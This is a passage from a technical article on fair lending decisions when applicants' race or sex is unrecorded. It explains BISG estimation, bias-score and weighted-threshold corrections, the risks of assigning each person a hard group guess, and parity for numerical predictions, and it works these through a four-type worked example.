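The census describes everyone in the country, but a lender's applicants are not a random sample of their neighbours. Suppose that in the neighbourhood that is 3 percent Black, Black residents are half as likely as others to apply for a certain loan. The odds for an applicant named Williams are then half as high, and the correct probability is 9 percent instead of 17. A lender that uses only census tables cannot detect this.

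The tables also go out of date. Until April 2026, the newest surname table came from the 2010 census. Almost all of the fastest-growing common surnames between 2010 and 2020 were predominantly Asian, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *List of Top 15 Last Names in the United States Has Changed* (2026). Surnames that recent immigrants brought with them are among the most likely to be missing from an old table.

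Classifiers can be less accurate outside the place where they were trained. Dasanaike and Imai trained their full-name model on voters in Alabama, Georgia, Louisiana and South Carolina. For Hispanic voters with unlisted surnames, the model reduced the average error by 75 percent in North Carolina but by only 34 percent in Florida, which has a larger Hispanic population than the training states. The X-ray classifier's 2.3 percent error comes from a single collection of images, so it doesn't show how accurate the classifier would be with another hospital's patients and equipment.

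A lender can fit a mixture model to its current applicants, so the training data isn't outdated. But the groups in this year's model may not be the same as those in last year's.

### When the categories do not fit

BISG can only estimate probabilities for the categories in the census tables, so it can't distinguish Chinese from Vietnamese applicants. It also works poorly for people of mixed race, who make up about 4 percent of the population but have few distinctive surnames or neighbourhoods. As a result, hardly anyone gets a high probability of being mixed race. A 50 percent probability of being Black reflects uncertainty about the person's race and doesn't mean that the person has one Black parent.

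Chasalow and colleagues' name lists partly solve this problem, because anyone can write a list for a group that has no census table. They tested the lists on Chinese and Japanese Americans in the 1900 census and on religious sects in Lebanon, and found that the probabilities were accurate and well calibrated. It is less clear that the lists would work for groups with very similar names, such as the English and the Irish.

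A classifier learns the categories used in its training sample, including any recording mistakes. If a bank's employees recorded race by looking at applicants, the classifier learns to predict what the employees would have guessed. With a mixture model, the analyst chooses the number of groups, but the method's mathematical conditions can limit that choice. Lin and Booth had to reduce race in the COMPAS data to "African" and "Non-African" to meet their counting condition.

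### Right on average, wrong for some people

Suppose 200 people each have an estimated 0.7 probability of belonging to a group, and 140 of them do belong. The estimate is calibrated across the 200 people, because 140 is 70% of 200. But suppose 100 of them live in rich areas, where 50 belong, and the other 100 live in poor areas, where 90 belong. Then the estimate is 20 percentage points too high for those in rich areas and 20 points too low for those in poor areas.

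BISG has errors of this kind. Dasanaike and Imai found it reasonably well calibrated across all voters, but much less so for those with unlisted surnames. They consider calibration among those voters less important because few researchers would study them separately. That is reasonable for estimating totals, but a lender has to decide on each applicant, including those with unlisted surnames. Errors that vary with income are a particular concern in lending because income also affects the outcome score.

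A classifier's scores can also be miscalibrated within an income band, even after they have been recalibrated for the sample as a whole. The lender can check each band if its sample with recorded groups is large enough. A lender using a mixture model has no recorded groups to check against, so it can't test even the overall calibration.

BISG users can check their estimates against recorded race where the law requires lenders to record it, as the CFPB did with mortgage applicants. But mortgage applicants are usually better off than applicants for credit cards or car loans, so this check covers few of the poorer applicants whose estimates a card or car lender would need to verify.

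## How should the estimated probability change a decision?

Suppose the lender correctly estimates how likely each applicant is to repay and how likely each is to belong to group b. It wants to narrow the gap between the groups' acceptance rates with as few extra mistakes as possible. The exact solution is to start from the decisions it would make if it ignored fairness and reverse some of them, beginning with the ones that narrow the gap most for each extra mistake.

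### What one reversal costs and what it achieves

An applicant of type 2 has a 45 percent chance of repaying, so the lender rejects them. Rejecting is right 55 percent of the time and accepting is right 45 percent of the time, so switching to acceptance adds 0.10 expected mistakes. This number is the model's confidence in its decision:

confidence = 2 × P(Y=Ŷ | x) − 1

Confidence is 0 when the estimated probability of repayment is 50% and 1 when it is 0% or 100%. It is 0.1 for types 2 and 3, 0.4 for type 1 and 0.6 for type 4. Reversing the decisions nearest the threshold reduces expected accuracy the least. Chen and colleagues cite research on university admissions that found the same pattern: when universities narrow a gender gap, the burden usually falls on applicants with borderline academic ability.

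The type 2 applicant also has a 60 percent chance of belonging to b. Each group has 200 members, so accepting this person raises b's expected acceptance rate by 0.6/200, or 0.3 percentage points, and a's by 0.4/200, or 0.2 points. The gap narrows by 0.1 points. For groups of any size, the effect of accepting someone is proportional to

P(b|x)/P(b) − P(a|x)/P(a)

which is 0.6/0.5 − 0.4/0.5 = 0.4 for type 2. The division by group size matters when one group is much smaller. If b made up only 10 percent of applicants, one more accepted member would move b's rate nine times as far as one more accepted member of a would move a's.

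Accepting the applicant helps b catch up when this expression is positive, and rejecting the applicant helps when it is negative. When it is zero, the applicant is exactly as likely to belong to b as the average applicant, and neither decision affects the gap.

Chen and colleagues divide the effect on the gap by the confidence and call the result the bias score. With b as the group that is behind, the score of someone the lender now rejects is

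bias score = [P(b|x)/P(b) − P(a|x)/P(a)] / confidence

For someone the lender now accepts, the sign is reversed, so a positive score always means that changing the decision would narrow the gap.

| Type | Decision now | Confidence | Effect on gap | Bias score | Gap closed by reversing the whole type | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reject | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3 | 30 points | 10 points |
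| 2 | Reject | 0.1 | 0.4 | 4 | 10 points | 2.5 points |
| 3 | Accept | 0.1 | 0.4 | 4 | 10 points | 2.5 points |
| 4 | Accept | 0.6 | 1.2 | 2 | 30 points | 15 points |

Changing decisions for types 1 and 4 has the largest effect on the gap, because their group membership is easiest to guess. But the model's repayment predictions are also more certain for these types, so changing their decisions causes more expected errors for the same reduction in the gap than changing decisions for types 2 and 3.

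### Largest scores first

Suppose the lender reversed a decision with a score of 2 and left alone one with a score of 4. It could undo the first reversal and narrow the gap by the same amount by reversing decisions with a score of 4, making half as many extra mistakes. So the most accurate rule reverses every decision with a score above some cutoff, which depends on how large a gap the lender will tolerate.

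Statisticians have used this reasoning since 1933, when Neyman and Pearson worked out which test detects the most real effects for a given rate of false alarms. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban, 2024) derives the fair rule directly from the Neyman-Pearson lemma, replacing detections with accuracy and false alarms with the gap.

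The rule predates the bias score. In *The cost of fairness in binary classification*, Menon and Williamson (2018) had already characterised the most accurate classifier under demographic parity and under equal opportunity, though without an explicit formula, as Zeng and colleagues note. Chen and colleagues extended the result to equalized odds and to several attributes at once.

In the four-type example, types 2 and 3 have the highest scores. The lender accepts type 2 and rejects type 3, which narrows the gap from 40 points to 20 but lowers accuracy from 65 percent to 60. A lender that tolerates a 20-point gap would stop there.

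The lender closes the rest of the gap by accepting people of type 1. Accepting all 100 would move the gap by 30 points, but the lender needs only 20, so it accepts two-thirds of these people, chosen at random. Both groups then have an acceptance rate of 66.7 percent, and accuracy is 53.3 percent.

Closing the first 20 points of the gap lowers accuracy by 5 points, and closing the last 20 lowers it by 6.7. Zeng and colleagues prove that each further equal reduction in the gap lowers accuracy by at least as much as the one before, because the lender has already made the reversals that lose the least accuracy for each point of the gap they close.

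An accuracy of 53.3 percent is poor, because the lender could also reach parity by accepting everyone, and would then be right 52.5 percent of the time. The example is a difficult one because low scores and membership of b are so closely linked that few decisions can be reversed to improve parity without losing much accuracy.

The number of loans has also changed, from 200 to about 267. Demographic parity requires the two groups to have equal acceptance rates but doesn't set the rate, so different corrections can select very different numbers of people. In *Reranking Individuals*, Goethals, Favier and Calders (2024) compare methods on a dataset where 23.9 percent of people have the positive outcome. One method selected 0.5 percent of people and another selected 39.3 percent. Goethals and colleagues argue that comparing the accuracy of two such methods means little, because most organisations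 can't choose freely how many people to select.

Fixing the number of loans can change the answer. If the lender has money for exactly 200 loans and insists on exact parity, its most accurate option is to accept types 1 and 4, the best and worst applicants, and reject types 2 and 3, who fall in between.

### Finding the cutoff from data

Real lenders don't have four tidy types, so they have to find the cutoff from a sample. Chen and colleagues call their procedure Modification with Bias Scores, or MBS. For demographic parity it works as follows:

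1. Train an outcome model for P(Y|x) and an auxiliary model for P(A|x), or get the auxiliary model from someone else.
2. Take a validation sample in which each person's group and outcome are on record, and compute everyone's bias score from the two models.
3. Sort the scores and try each one as the cutoff. For each, measure the gap and the accuracy that would result.
4. Keep the most accurate cutoff whose gap is within the tolerance.

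For each new applicant, the lender computes a score from the form and reverses its usual decision if the score is past the cutoff. It never needs the applicant's recorded group. To tighten or loosen the tolerance, the lender repeats only the last step, without retraining.

The lender chooses the cutoff using the actual groups of people in the validation sample. If the auxiliary model is somewhat wrong, the lender will reverse decisions for the wrong people, but the gap it measures will still be the gap between the actual groups.

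### A threshold for each person

Xian and Zhao arrive at the same rule in a form that is easier to apply. In their method, LinearPost, each group has its own threshold, and an applicant whose group is unknown faces the average of these, weighted by the probability of belonging to each group:

threshold for x = P(a|x) × t_a + P(b|x) × t_b

For exact parity in the four-type example, t_a is 5/6 and t_b is 1/6. A type 2 applicant is 60 percent likely to belong to b, so the weighted average that applies to them is 0.4 × 5/6 + 0.6 × 1/6 = 0.433.

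| Type | Probability of repaying | Probability of belonging to b | Threshold | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.8 | 0.30 | Tie: accept two-thirds |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.6 | 0.433 | Accept |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.4 | 0.567 | Reject |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.2 | 0.70 | Accept |

A cutoff on the bias score is equivalent to this rule. With a cutoff of 3, the lender accepts a loss of accuracy whenever it reduces the gap by at least three times as much, and the thresholds in the table follow from that ratio by algebra. If the lender knew for certain that someone belonged to b, the average would equal t_b, and the rule would become the group-specific thresholds of Hardt and colleagues.

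Zeng and colleagues show that the correction takes the same form when bad loans cost more and the starting threshold is above 1/2.

### The linear program and its prices

Xian and Zhao find the group thresholds with a linear program, an optimisation problem in which the goal and all the constraints are weighted sums. It is like a spreadsheet with a row for each person in a sample and two columns, one for the probability of accepting that person and one for the probability of rejecting them. A computer fills in the cells to minimise the expected number of mistakes, while making each row add up to 1 and keeping each group's acceptance rate within half the tolerance of a common rate, which it also calculates. For these acceptance rates, someone with a 0.6 probability of belonging to b counts as six-tenths of a member.

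The completed spreadsheet doesn't help with the next applicant, who isn't in it. But solving a linear program also produces a dual weight for each constraint, which measures how much the best result would improve per unit of loosening if the constraint were slightly looser. At exact parity in the example, allowing a gap of one percentage point would raise accuracy by a third of a point, so the dual weight is 1/3.

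Dividing the price by each group's share of applicants gives 2/3. The lender subtracts this amount from the risk of accepting a member of b and adds it to the risk of accepting a member of a. For a type 2 applicant, the risk of a mistake is 0.55 if the lender accepts and 0.45 if it rejects. The lender subtracts 0.6 of the 2/3 and adds back 0.4 of it, which lowers the risk of accepting to 0.417, so it accepts. For a type 3 applicant, these weights are reversed. The risk of accepting rises from 0.45 to 0.583, compared with 0.55 for rejecting, so the lender rejects.

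The same method works with more than two possible decisions, such as a standard loan, a smaller loan and a refusal. The lender adjusts each option's risk up or down using the applicant's estimated group probabilities, then picks the option with the lowest result.

LinearPost's linear program uses only the forms, because the two models' estimates replace recorded groups and outcomes. A lender with two unconnected tables could therefore run it for demographic parity, while MBS would need a validation sample that this lender doesn't have. But any error in the auxiliary model directly affects LinearPost's thresholds, and the procedure has no step that would detect it. Xian and Zhao recommend calibrating the auxiliary model on extra labelled data when the lender wants a very small gap.

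### Ties and lotteries

All 100 people of type 1 have the same form, so a rule without randomness must accept all of them or none. If the lender accepts them all along with types 2 and 4, b's acceptance rate is 10 points above a's. If it accepts none of them, b's rate remains 20 points below a's. Only a lottery within type 1 gives both parity and 53.3 percent accuracy.

Zeng and colleagues show that the best rule may have to randomise when a noticeable share of people sit exactly on the threshold, as happens when the form has only a few possible answers. The problem also arises without estimated groups. Alabdulmohsin (2020), in *Fair Classification via Unconstrained Optimization*, proves that the best group-specific rules may need to randomise at the threshold. Chen and colleagues avoid the issue by assuming scores vary continuously, so that exact ties almost never occur. Xian and Zhao break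 ties by adding random noise, about a ten-thousandth the size of the risk estimates, each time someone applies the rule.

The drawback is that two applicants with identical forms can get different answers, which Xian and Zhao acknowledge people may see as unfair. They offer the alternative of dropping the noise and accepting approximate parity. In the four-type example, the lender can reach exact parity without a lottery by accepting types 1 and 4 or by accepting everyone, and either option is right 52.5 percent of the time. The lender loses less than one percentage point of accuracy compared with the lottery, which seems a small loss for treating identical applicants identically. When the form has dozens of numerical columns, ties are rare, so the lender seldom faces this choice.

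### Equal opportunity and equalized odds

Under equal opportunity, the lender compares acceptance rates only among people who would repay. The effect of accepting someone then depends on the probability that they belong to b and would repay, written P(b, Y=1|x):

P(b, Y=1|x)/P(b, Y=1) − P(a, Y=1|x)/P(a, Y=1)

Dividing by the confidence gives a bias score as before, and the lender again looks for a single cutoff.

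This changes the order of the reversals. Suppose, as before, that members of a and b repay equally often within each type. The gap in true positive rates starts at 37.5 points, and the bias scores of types 1 to 4 are about 2.2, 6.2, 1.0 and 2.3. Type 2 still comes first, but type 3 drops from joint first to last. Rejecting type 3 would deny loans to 27 percent of a's good borrowers and 25 percent of b's, so it would barely change the gap.

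Accepting type 2 narrows the gap to 22 points and lowers accuracy by 2.5 points, which is a reasonable trade-off. Type 4 has the next-highest score, so the most accurate way to close the remaining gap is to reject about 63 percent of the best applicants at random. Accuracy then falls to 53 percent, almost as low as if the lender accepted everyone. Hardly any lender would do this. Mathematically, refusing a loan to a member of a is as good a way to narrow the gap as granting one to a member of b, so a lender that disagrees has to add a separate constraint.

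Equalized odds involves two gaps, one among people who would repay and one among people who wouldn't, so each applicant has two bias scores, s₁ and s₀. Chen and colleagues prove that the best rule weighs them together and reverses the decision when

z₀ × s₀ + z₁ × s₁ > 1

On a plot of the two scores, this is a straight line with the reversals on one side. To find it, they take a subset of the validation sample, draw a line through every pair of points, and keep the most accurate line that satisfies the tolerance. For one dataset they used 3,000 points, which meant trying about 4.5 million lines. A quicker version tries a fixed set of directions and looks for the best cutoff along each.

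When a lender has two gaps to manage, there is no single ranking of people from most to least biased. A reversal that narrows one gap can widen the other, so which reversals are useful depends on what else the lender has changed. In simulated data, Chen and colleagues found that some decisions reversed to meet a 15 percent tolerance went back to their original values when they tightened the tolerance to 1 percent.

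Both criteria require the joint probability P(A,Y|x). With two groups and two outcomes, this means a model with four classes: members of a who repay, members of a who don't, and the same two classes for b. Xian and Zhao suggest using two models instead, one that predicts the group from the form and one that predicts repayment from the form and the group, and multiplying their probabilities.

A lender with unconnected tables can instead multiply P(A|x) by the ordinary outcome score P(Y|x), but the result is correct only if the groups repay equally often within each type. Multiplication assigns 27 of the 45 good borrowers in type 2 to b. If the true number were 33, the lender would underestimate how much accepting type 2 helps b's good borrowers, and it couldn't discover the error from the two tables alone.

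### More than two groups, and more than one attribute

A lender may want parity by both race and sex. Yang, Huang and Chang (2026) distinguish two versions of this goal in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features*. Independent fairness compares races with one another and, separately, men with women. Intersectional fairness compares every combination of race and sex, such as Black women and White men.

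Independent and intersectional fairness can differ greatly. Suppose there are 100 applicants in each combination of Black or White and male or female, and a lender accepts all the Black men, all the White women, and nobody else. Half of each race and half of each sex get loans, so independent fairness holds perfectly even though no Black woman gets a loan. Intersectional fairness would rule this out, and satisfying it also limits the gaps between races and between sexes.

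The rule keeps its general form in either version. Chen and colleagues give each applicant one bias score for every gap that the lender wants to limit and combine the scores in a weighted sum, as with equalized odds. Yang and colleagues show that the best threshold is the usual one plus a correction. The correction is a weighted sum of the applicant's probabilities of belonging to each group, with each probability divided by that group's size. Yang and colleagues also extend the result to lenders that limit the ratio between acceptance rates rather than the difference, and to accuracy parity, which requires the model to be wrong equally often for every group.

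The difficulty is that combining attributes creates many groups. Six racial categories and two sexes make 12 combinations, and five age bands raise that to 60. Each combination needs a weight and a probability estimate from the auxiliary model. Few applicants will have a high probability of belonging to any of the smaller groups. Xian and Zhao point out that the number of groups grows exponentially with the number of attributes, and they leave faster methods to future work.

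The lender can also build the correction into the outcome model and skip the separate adjustment. The extended version of *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) proves that training with a different error penalty for each person leads to the same best rule. The penalty for wrongly accepting someone is that person's corrected threshold, and the penalty for wrongly rejecting them is one minus the threshold. For a type 2 applicant at exact parity, these are 0.433 and 0.567. The lender then needs group probabilities for the people in its training data but not for new applicants. Yang and colleagues present this partly as a response to legal worries about altering a model's outputs, although both methods aim at the same decisions.

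### Who loses

At a gap of 20 points, the lender accepts type 2 and rejects type 3, even though 55 percent of type 3 would repay and only 45 percent of type 2 would. Type 3 includes 40 members of b, the group the correction is supposed to help. Because their forms look more like those of group a, they lose their loans to less qualified applicants, 60 of whom are also members of b. The contrast is greater at exact parity, where two-thirds of type 1 get loans with a 30 percent chance of repaying while everyone in type 3 is still rejected.

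This reordering is the basis of the best-known objection to attribute-blind corrections, which Lipton and co-authors made in 2018 against methods that use the attribute during training but not at test time. They argued that if other features are correlated with the group, such a method still treats the groups differently, only less openly. Within each group, it also favours people with typical features over people with unusual ones. And it loses more accuracy than separate thresholds for each group would for the same reduction in the gap. They concluded that an organisation that wants to narrow a gap should use the attribute openly.

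*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) illustrates the argument with university applicants. A blind method can reach parity between men and women by favouring applicants in sub-fields that more women have historically chosen, such as human-computer interaction, and penalising those in fields with more men, such as machine learning. A correction meant to benefit women then leaves a woman who applies to study machine learning worse off. The paper adds that the correction affects incentives, and so risks amplifying the injustice it was meant to reduce.

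The four-type example supports the point about accuracy. Suppose the lender could see each applicant's group, and members of a and b repay equally often within each type. The lender could reach parity by accepting two-thirds of the members of b in type 2 and rejecting two-thirds of the members of a in type 3. This would change only 80 decisions, all borderline, and accuracy would be 63 percent instead of 53.3 percent. Within each group, nobody would lose a loan to someone less qualified.

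The lender can't use group thresholds because it can't see each applicant's group. Among rules that use only the form, the bias-score rule is the most accurate, and the 9.7-point gap between it and the group thresholds is due to the missing information. I think this is a sound defense of the rule, but only against other rules that use only the form and have the same tolerance.

 A lender that finds the reordering unacceptable can still choose a looser tolerance or leave its decisions alone.

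Goethals and colleagues prove that reordering people within a group makes sense in principle only if the data undervalue some members of the group relative to others. They compare the scores a model learns from biased data with the scores it would learn in a fair world. In their example, women earn 10 percent less than men at every level of education, so the model's scores for women are 10 percent too low, but the order within each group is still right. A threshold of 0.5 for men and 0.45 for women removes the bias exactly, and moving anyone up or down within a group would only add errors.

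Repayment data can be biased within groups. If earlier lenders gave worse terms to people with surnames typical of b, and the worse terms caused more defaults, the data would understate how likely applicants with a high probability of belonging to b are to repay. Lowering the threshold for them would partly undo the damage. But the lender would need evidence that this had happened, and the bias score doesn't provide any, because it leads to the same reversals whether or not the data are biased within groups.

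The amount of reordering also depends on how well the form predicts the group. Chen and colleagues show that if the form predicts everyone's group with certainty, their rule becomes a separate threshold for each group and the reordering disappears. Bharti and colleagues could predict sex from chest X-rays with few errors, so most patients there would face a threshold close to their own group's. If the form contains almost no information about the group, a rule based on it can't produce much of a demographic parity gap, so there is little to correct.

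The objection is strongest between these extremes, where the form predicts the group well enough to create a gap but not well enough to identify its members. The Taiwanese credit data are an example. A lender that used them to narrow a gap between men and women would in practice raise or lower its threshold according to applicants' marital status, age and amount of existing credit.

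## Why not simply guess each person's group and apply group rules?

The bias score and the weighted threshold both need group probabilities for each applicant, but most fairness corrections require a column recording each person's group. A common shortcut is for the lender to assign each applicant to their most likely group, treat that guess as the truth, and run a standard attribute-aware correction, such as the separate thresholds that Hardt and colleagues proposed. Wang and colleagues list labels from a separate classifier among the usual substitutes for missing demographic data.

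Guessing each person's group and applying group rules works with existing software and is easy to explain. But it can leave a large gap between the real groups even when the lender's own figures show none.

### The shortcut in the four-type example

Applicants of types 1 and 2 are more likely to belong to group b, and those of types 3 and 4 to group a. The lender therefore guesses b for everyone in types 1 and 2 and a for everyone else, and is wrong about 120 of the 400 applicants. The most accurate way to give both guessed groups the same acceptance rate is to accept the better half of each, types 2 and 4.

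| | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Guessed to be in b | 100 of 200 | 50% |
| Guessed to be in a | 100 of 200 | 50% |
| Really in b | 80 of 200 | 40% |
| Really in a | 120 of 200 | 60% |

The 20-point gap comes from which types the lender accepts within each guessed group. Among people guessed to be b, the lender accepts type 2, which is 60 percent b, and rejects type 1, which is 80 percent b. Among people guessed to be a, it accepts type 4, which is 20 percent b, and rejects type 3, which is 40 percent b. Both choices favour members of a, but the lender can't see this because everyone in a guessed group has the same label.

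At a tolerance of 20 points, the bias-score rule accepts types 2 and 4, so the shortcut reverses sensible decisions here. The lender thinks it has finished, but to reach real parity it would also have to accept two-thirds of type 1. That would raise guessed b's acceptance rate to 83 percent while guessed a's stayed at 50, and a lender that trusted its guesses would see this as a 33-point bias against a.

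The probabilities would have been enough to detect the remaining gap without anyone's recorded group. Among the 200 people accepted, the expected number of members of b is 100 × 0.6 + 100 × 0.2 = 80.

### Fair to the guess, unfair to the group

In May 2026, Generali Lince and colleagues showed that a prediction can be statistically independent of a person's most likely group without being independent of their true group. They call the result folklore, but they couldn't find a precise reference, so they proved it with counterexamples.

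One example has two groups of equal size, "plus" and "minus", and a single feature x between 0 and 1, which is also the outcome. In the plus group, 80 percent of people are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, and the other 20 percent between 0.75 and 1. In the minus group, 60 percent are between 0.5 and 0.75, and 40 percent between 0.75 and 1. The best guess is "plus" when x is below 0.5 and "minus" when it is above, which is right for 90 percent of people.

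To equalise the guessed groups with the smallest changes, the correction adds 0.3 to every prediction below 0.5 and subtracts 0.2 from every prediction above it. Both guessed groups then have predictions spread evenly from 0.3 to 0.8. But a lender that accepted everyone above 0.55 would accept 60 percent of the real plus group and 40 percent of the real minus group. This is the same 20-point gap as in the four-type example, although the guesses here are wrong only a third as often. The gap arises because the guess puts plus members with high values of x in the minus group, where they make up a third of the top half.

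The proposition also applies when a lender fits its correction on people whose groups are recorded and guesses groups only for new applicants. In the four-type example, the group thresholds that would give exact parity if the lender knew everyone's group leave a 27-point gap when it has to guess. A hard-guess baseline also fell short in the regression experiments by Generali Lince and colleagues.

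### When the guessing errors are random

The best argument for guessing each person's group is a theorem about the equalized odds method of Hardt and colleagues. This method starts from a yes-or-no prediction and sets four probabilities of acceptance, one for each combination of prediction and group, to minimize errors while satisfying equalized odds. In *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information*, Awasthi, Kleindessner and Morgenstern (2019) studied what happens when some of the group labels in the data used to set these probabilities are wrong.

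They proved that the correction can't make either gap larger than it was at the start, provided that two conditions hold:

- Among people with the same true group and the same true outcome, the guess is independent of the original prediction.
- For each outcome, the share of a that is guessed wrongly and the share of b that is guessed wrongly add up to at most 100 percent, and neither share is itself 100 percent.

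Even guessing by coin flip meets the condition on error rates. If the guesses are better than coin flips and there was already a gap, the gap shrinks. The remaining gap is at most the original gap multiplied by the sum of two shares, both measured among people with the outcome in question: the share of people guessed to be in group a who belong to b, and the share of people guessed to be in group b who belong to a. If each share is 30 percent, at most 60 percent of the original gap remains.

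However, the theorem assumes that the lender knows each new applicant's real group and that only the past data contain guesses. Awasthi and colleagues have in mind cases like hiring, where an employer can easily check the attribute for a new applicant. The theorem doesn't cover lenders that don't know new applicants' groups, who are the most likely to want the shortcut.

Suppose 100 members of group a and 100 members of group b would repay, and the lender's model accepts 80 and 40 of them. The lender guesses the wrong group for a random 30 percent of each. The guessed groups then have acceptance rates of 68 and 52 percent, so the gap appears to be 16 points when it is really 40. To close the apparent gap, the lender turns down 16 of every 68 people it would have accepted in a. This reduces the true gap to 21 points if the lender knows new applicants' real groups, but only to 30 if it has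 to guess those too.

Mozannar, Ohannessian and Srebro (2020), in *Fair Learning with Private Demographic Data*, studied a case where the errors are random. To protect their privacy, people report their group through a random device that gives the true answer with a known probability. A decision rule that ignores the reported group treats the reported groups exactly equally if and only if it treats the real groups exactly equally. This need not hold for a rule that uses the reported group, and Mozannar and colleagues constructed one that satisfies equalized odds for the reported groups but not for the real ones. Their own method uses the reported group but accounts for the known error rate.

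### The cost in accuracy

Random errors in the group data usually don't make the corrected decisions less accurate, because they make the groups look more alike and the method then changes the decisions less. Awasthi and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the correction causes no more errors with noisy groups than with true ones. Each combination of group and outcome must make up a quarter of the people, the guesses must be equally unreliable for all four combinations and no worse than coin flips, and the original prediction must be better than chance in each group. They first conjectured that the result held more generally, but later found exceptions. In the exception they report in most detail, the error rate rose only from 40 to 40.7 percent.

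Another test of the method used data on 1,885 people to predict whether each had used a particular drug in the past decade. A classifier guessed gender from scores for neuroticism and agreeableness, and was wrong 40 percent of the time. The model predicting drug use relied on other features. As in the theorem, the correction used guessed gender in training and real gender at test time.

| Drug | Gap among users (points) | Gap among non-users (points) | Error, no correction | Error, guessed gender | Error, real gender |
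|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amphetamines | 8.5 → 7.6 | 10.6 → 6.5 | 31.7% | 33.9% | 35.2% |
| Benzodiazepines | 7.4 → 6.4 | 13.2 → 10.0 | 35.1% | 36.9% | 39.0% |
| Cannabis | 9.2 → 9.1 | 5.2 → 7.3 | 21.4% | 22.7% | 25.5% |

Most of the gaps shrank a little, about as much as one could expect from such poor guesses. The gap among people who had not used cannabis grew. Awasthi and colleagues attribute this to the limited sample, since the gap also grew when they used real gender throughout.

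### Guesses and predictions from the same form

The theorem depends on the guess being independent of the prediction, which is hard to believe when both come from the same application form. The condition fails completely in the four-type example, where the lender's original rule accepts everyone whose guessed group is a and rejects everyone whose guessed group is b. Members of b who would repay therefore get a loan exactly when their group is guessed wrongly.

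Much smaller failures can also do harm. Awasthi and colleagues give an example in which a model accepts 65 percent of qualified people in one group, 60 percent in the other, and no unqualified people. The group guesses are wrong only for 15 percent of the qualified people the model rejects in the better-off group, or about 5 percent of that group's qualified members. Counting these people in the other group makes the acceptance rates appear to be 69 and 57 percent. The correction then overshoots, and the group that was 5 points ahead ends up 6 points behind.

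Using different features for the guess and the prediction makes independence more likely. Awasthi and colleagues suggest guessing race from surnames and predicting creditworthiness from income. But BISG also uses addresses, and it tends to misclassify Black applicants in wealthy, mostly White neighbourhoods, who probably have higher incomes. The guessing errors would then be related to the loan decisions even if the loan model never used an address.

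Awasthi, Beutel and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Fairness of Machine Learning Models Under Uncertain and Incomplete Information*, measured independence in two datasets. For 2,883 English and German footballers, one model guessed nationality from names and another predicted high wages from age and playing ability. Independence held approximately. It clearly failed in the Adult income data, where the two models used mostly the same columns. Bharti and colleagues point out that a lender with two unconnected tables can't run this check.

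Tests with artificial random errors don't settle whether guessed groups are good enough. *When Fair Classification Meets Noisy Protected Attributes* (Ghosh, Kvitca and Wilson, 2023) compared 14 classifiers on four datasets, flipping each person's recorded sex with a probability of between 10 and 90 percent. Several standard methods stayed roughly fair to the real sexes at every error rate, including 50 percent. At that rate the flipped labels contain no information about sex, so accurate labels can't be the reason these methods stayed fair. Two post-processing methods that used the label at test time did badly or erratically, but they were also the least fair when there were no errors.

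*Preserving AUC Fairness in Learning with Noisy Protected Groups* (2025) tested deepfake detection using group labels predicted by CLIP, a model that matches images with text. A detector trained directly on those labels did worse than a method designed to allow for wrong labels.

### When a hard guess is good enough

A hard guess is easiest to defend when it is almost always right. Suppose the two groups are equally large and the lender guesses wrongly for 2 percent of each. Guessed b and real b then differ in 2 percent of their members, so their acceptance rates differ by at most 2 points. The same is true of a, so if the guessed groups have equal acceptance rates, those of the real groups differ by at most 4 points. If the lender guessed wrongly for 30 percent of each group, the limit would be 60 points, which is too loose to be useful.

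The chest X-rays are close to the favourable case, because the classifier rarely got a patient's sex wrong. Bharti and colleagues found that correcting with guessed sex left a smaller true gap than their own method, which minimises the largest gap consistent with the available data. They note that a hospital without recorded sex could not have known this.

When guesses are less accurate, the lender has little reason to discard the probabilities, since it usually has to estimate them before guessing. Discarding them can leave a small group with nobody assigned to it. If group b makes up 10 percent of applicants and nobody has more than a 40 percent chance of belonging to it, the lender guesses a for everyone and finds no gap to correct. Mixed-race Americans are in roughly this position under BISG.

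A hard guess also exaggerates small differences between people. In the four-type example, the shortcut sets a threshold above 0.55 for an applicant with a 49 percent chance of belonging to b, and at most 0.45 for one with a 51 percent chance. With the weighted thresholds for exact parity, their thresholds would be 0.507 and 0.493.

Sometimes a lender has only the labels, perhaps because it bought them from another company. If it also has a sample with recorded groups and outcome scores, it can turn the labels back into probabilities by calculating the share of people with each label who belong to b. It should do this separately at each level of the outcome score. In the four-type example, a single calculation would give everyone labelled b a probability of 0.7 and would still hide the 20-point gap. Separate calculations would recover the original probabilities of 0.8 for type 1 and 0.6 for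 type 2.

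## What changes when the prediction is a number instead of a yes or no?

Many models produce a number that people use directly, such as a salary offer, an interest rate or a risk score. There is no single acceptance rate to equalise, so demographic parity requires the whole distribution of predictions to be the same in every group. For example, the share of people whose offer falls in a given salary bracket must be the same in every group.

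Making the average prediction equal across groups doesn't ensure that equal shares of each group are above a cutoff. Suppose an employer predicts a salary of $50,000 for everyone in group b, $30,000 for half of group a and $70,000 for the other half. Both groups average $50,000, but if the employer interviews only candidates predicted to earn more than $60,000, it interviews half of group a and nobody from group b. If the whole distribution of predictions is the same for both groups, equal shares of each are above every cutoff.

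In *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework*, Divol and Gaucher (2024) give the example of an employer who predicts candidates' market salaries from their skills, where past bias has made salaries unequal between the groups. Predicting the same salary for everyone would satisfy demographic parity, but the predictions would not be useful. Divol and Gaucher therefore look for the prediction with the smallest average squared error among all those that satisfy parity.

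If the employer has each candidate's group on record, a simple formula gives the adjusted prediction. The employer finds the candidate's rank within their own group, looks up the predicted salary at that rank in both groups, and averages the two, weighted by group size. If the groups are equally large, a candidate in the middle of group b gets the average of the two groups' middle predicted salaries.

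### The signed group weight

Without the recorded group, the best prediction depends on only two numbers for each candidate, as Divol and Gaucher prove. One is h, the ordinary prediction. The other is a signed group weight, the same expression that measured how much one loan would change the gap in acceptance rates:

d = P(b|x)/P(b) − P(a|x)/P(a)

In the four-type example, d is 1.2 for type 1, 0.4 for type 2, −0.4 for type 3 and −1.2 for type 4. Two candidates with the same h and d get the same corrected salary, no matter how much their application forms differ.

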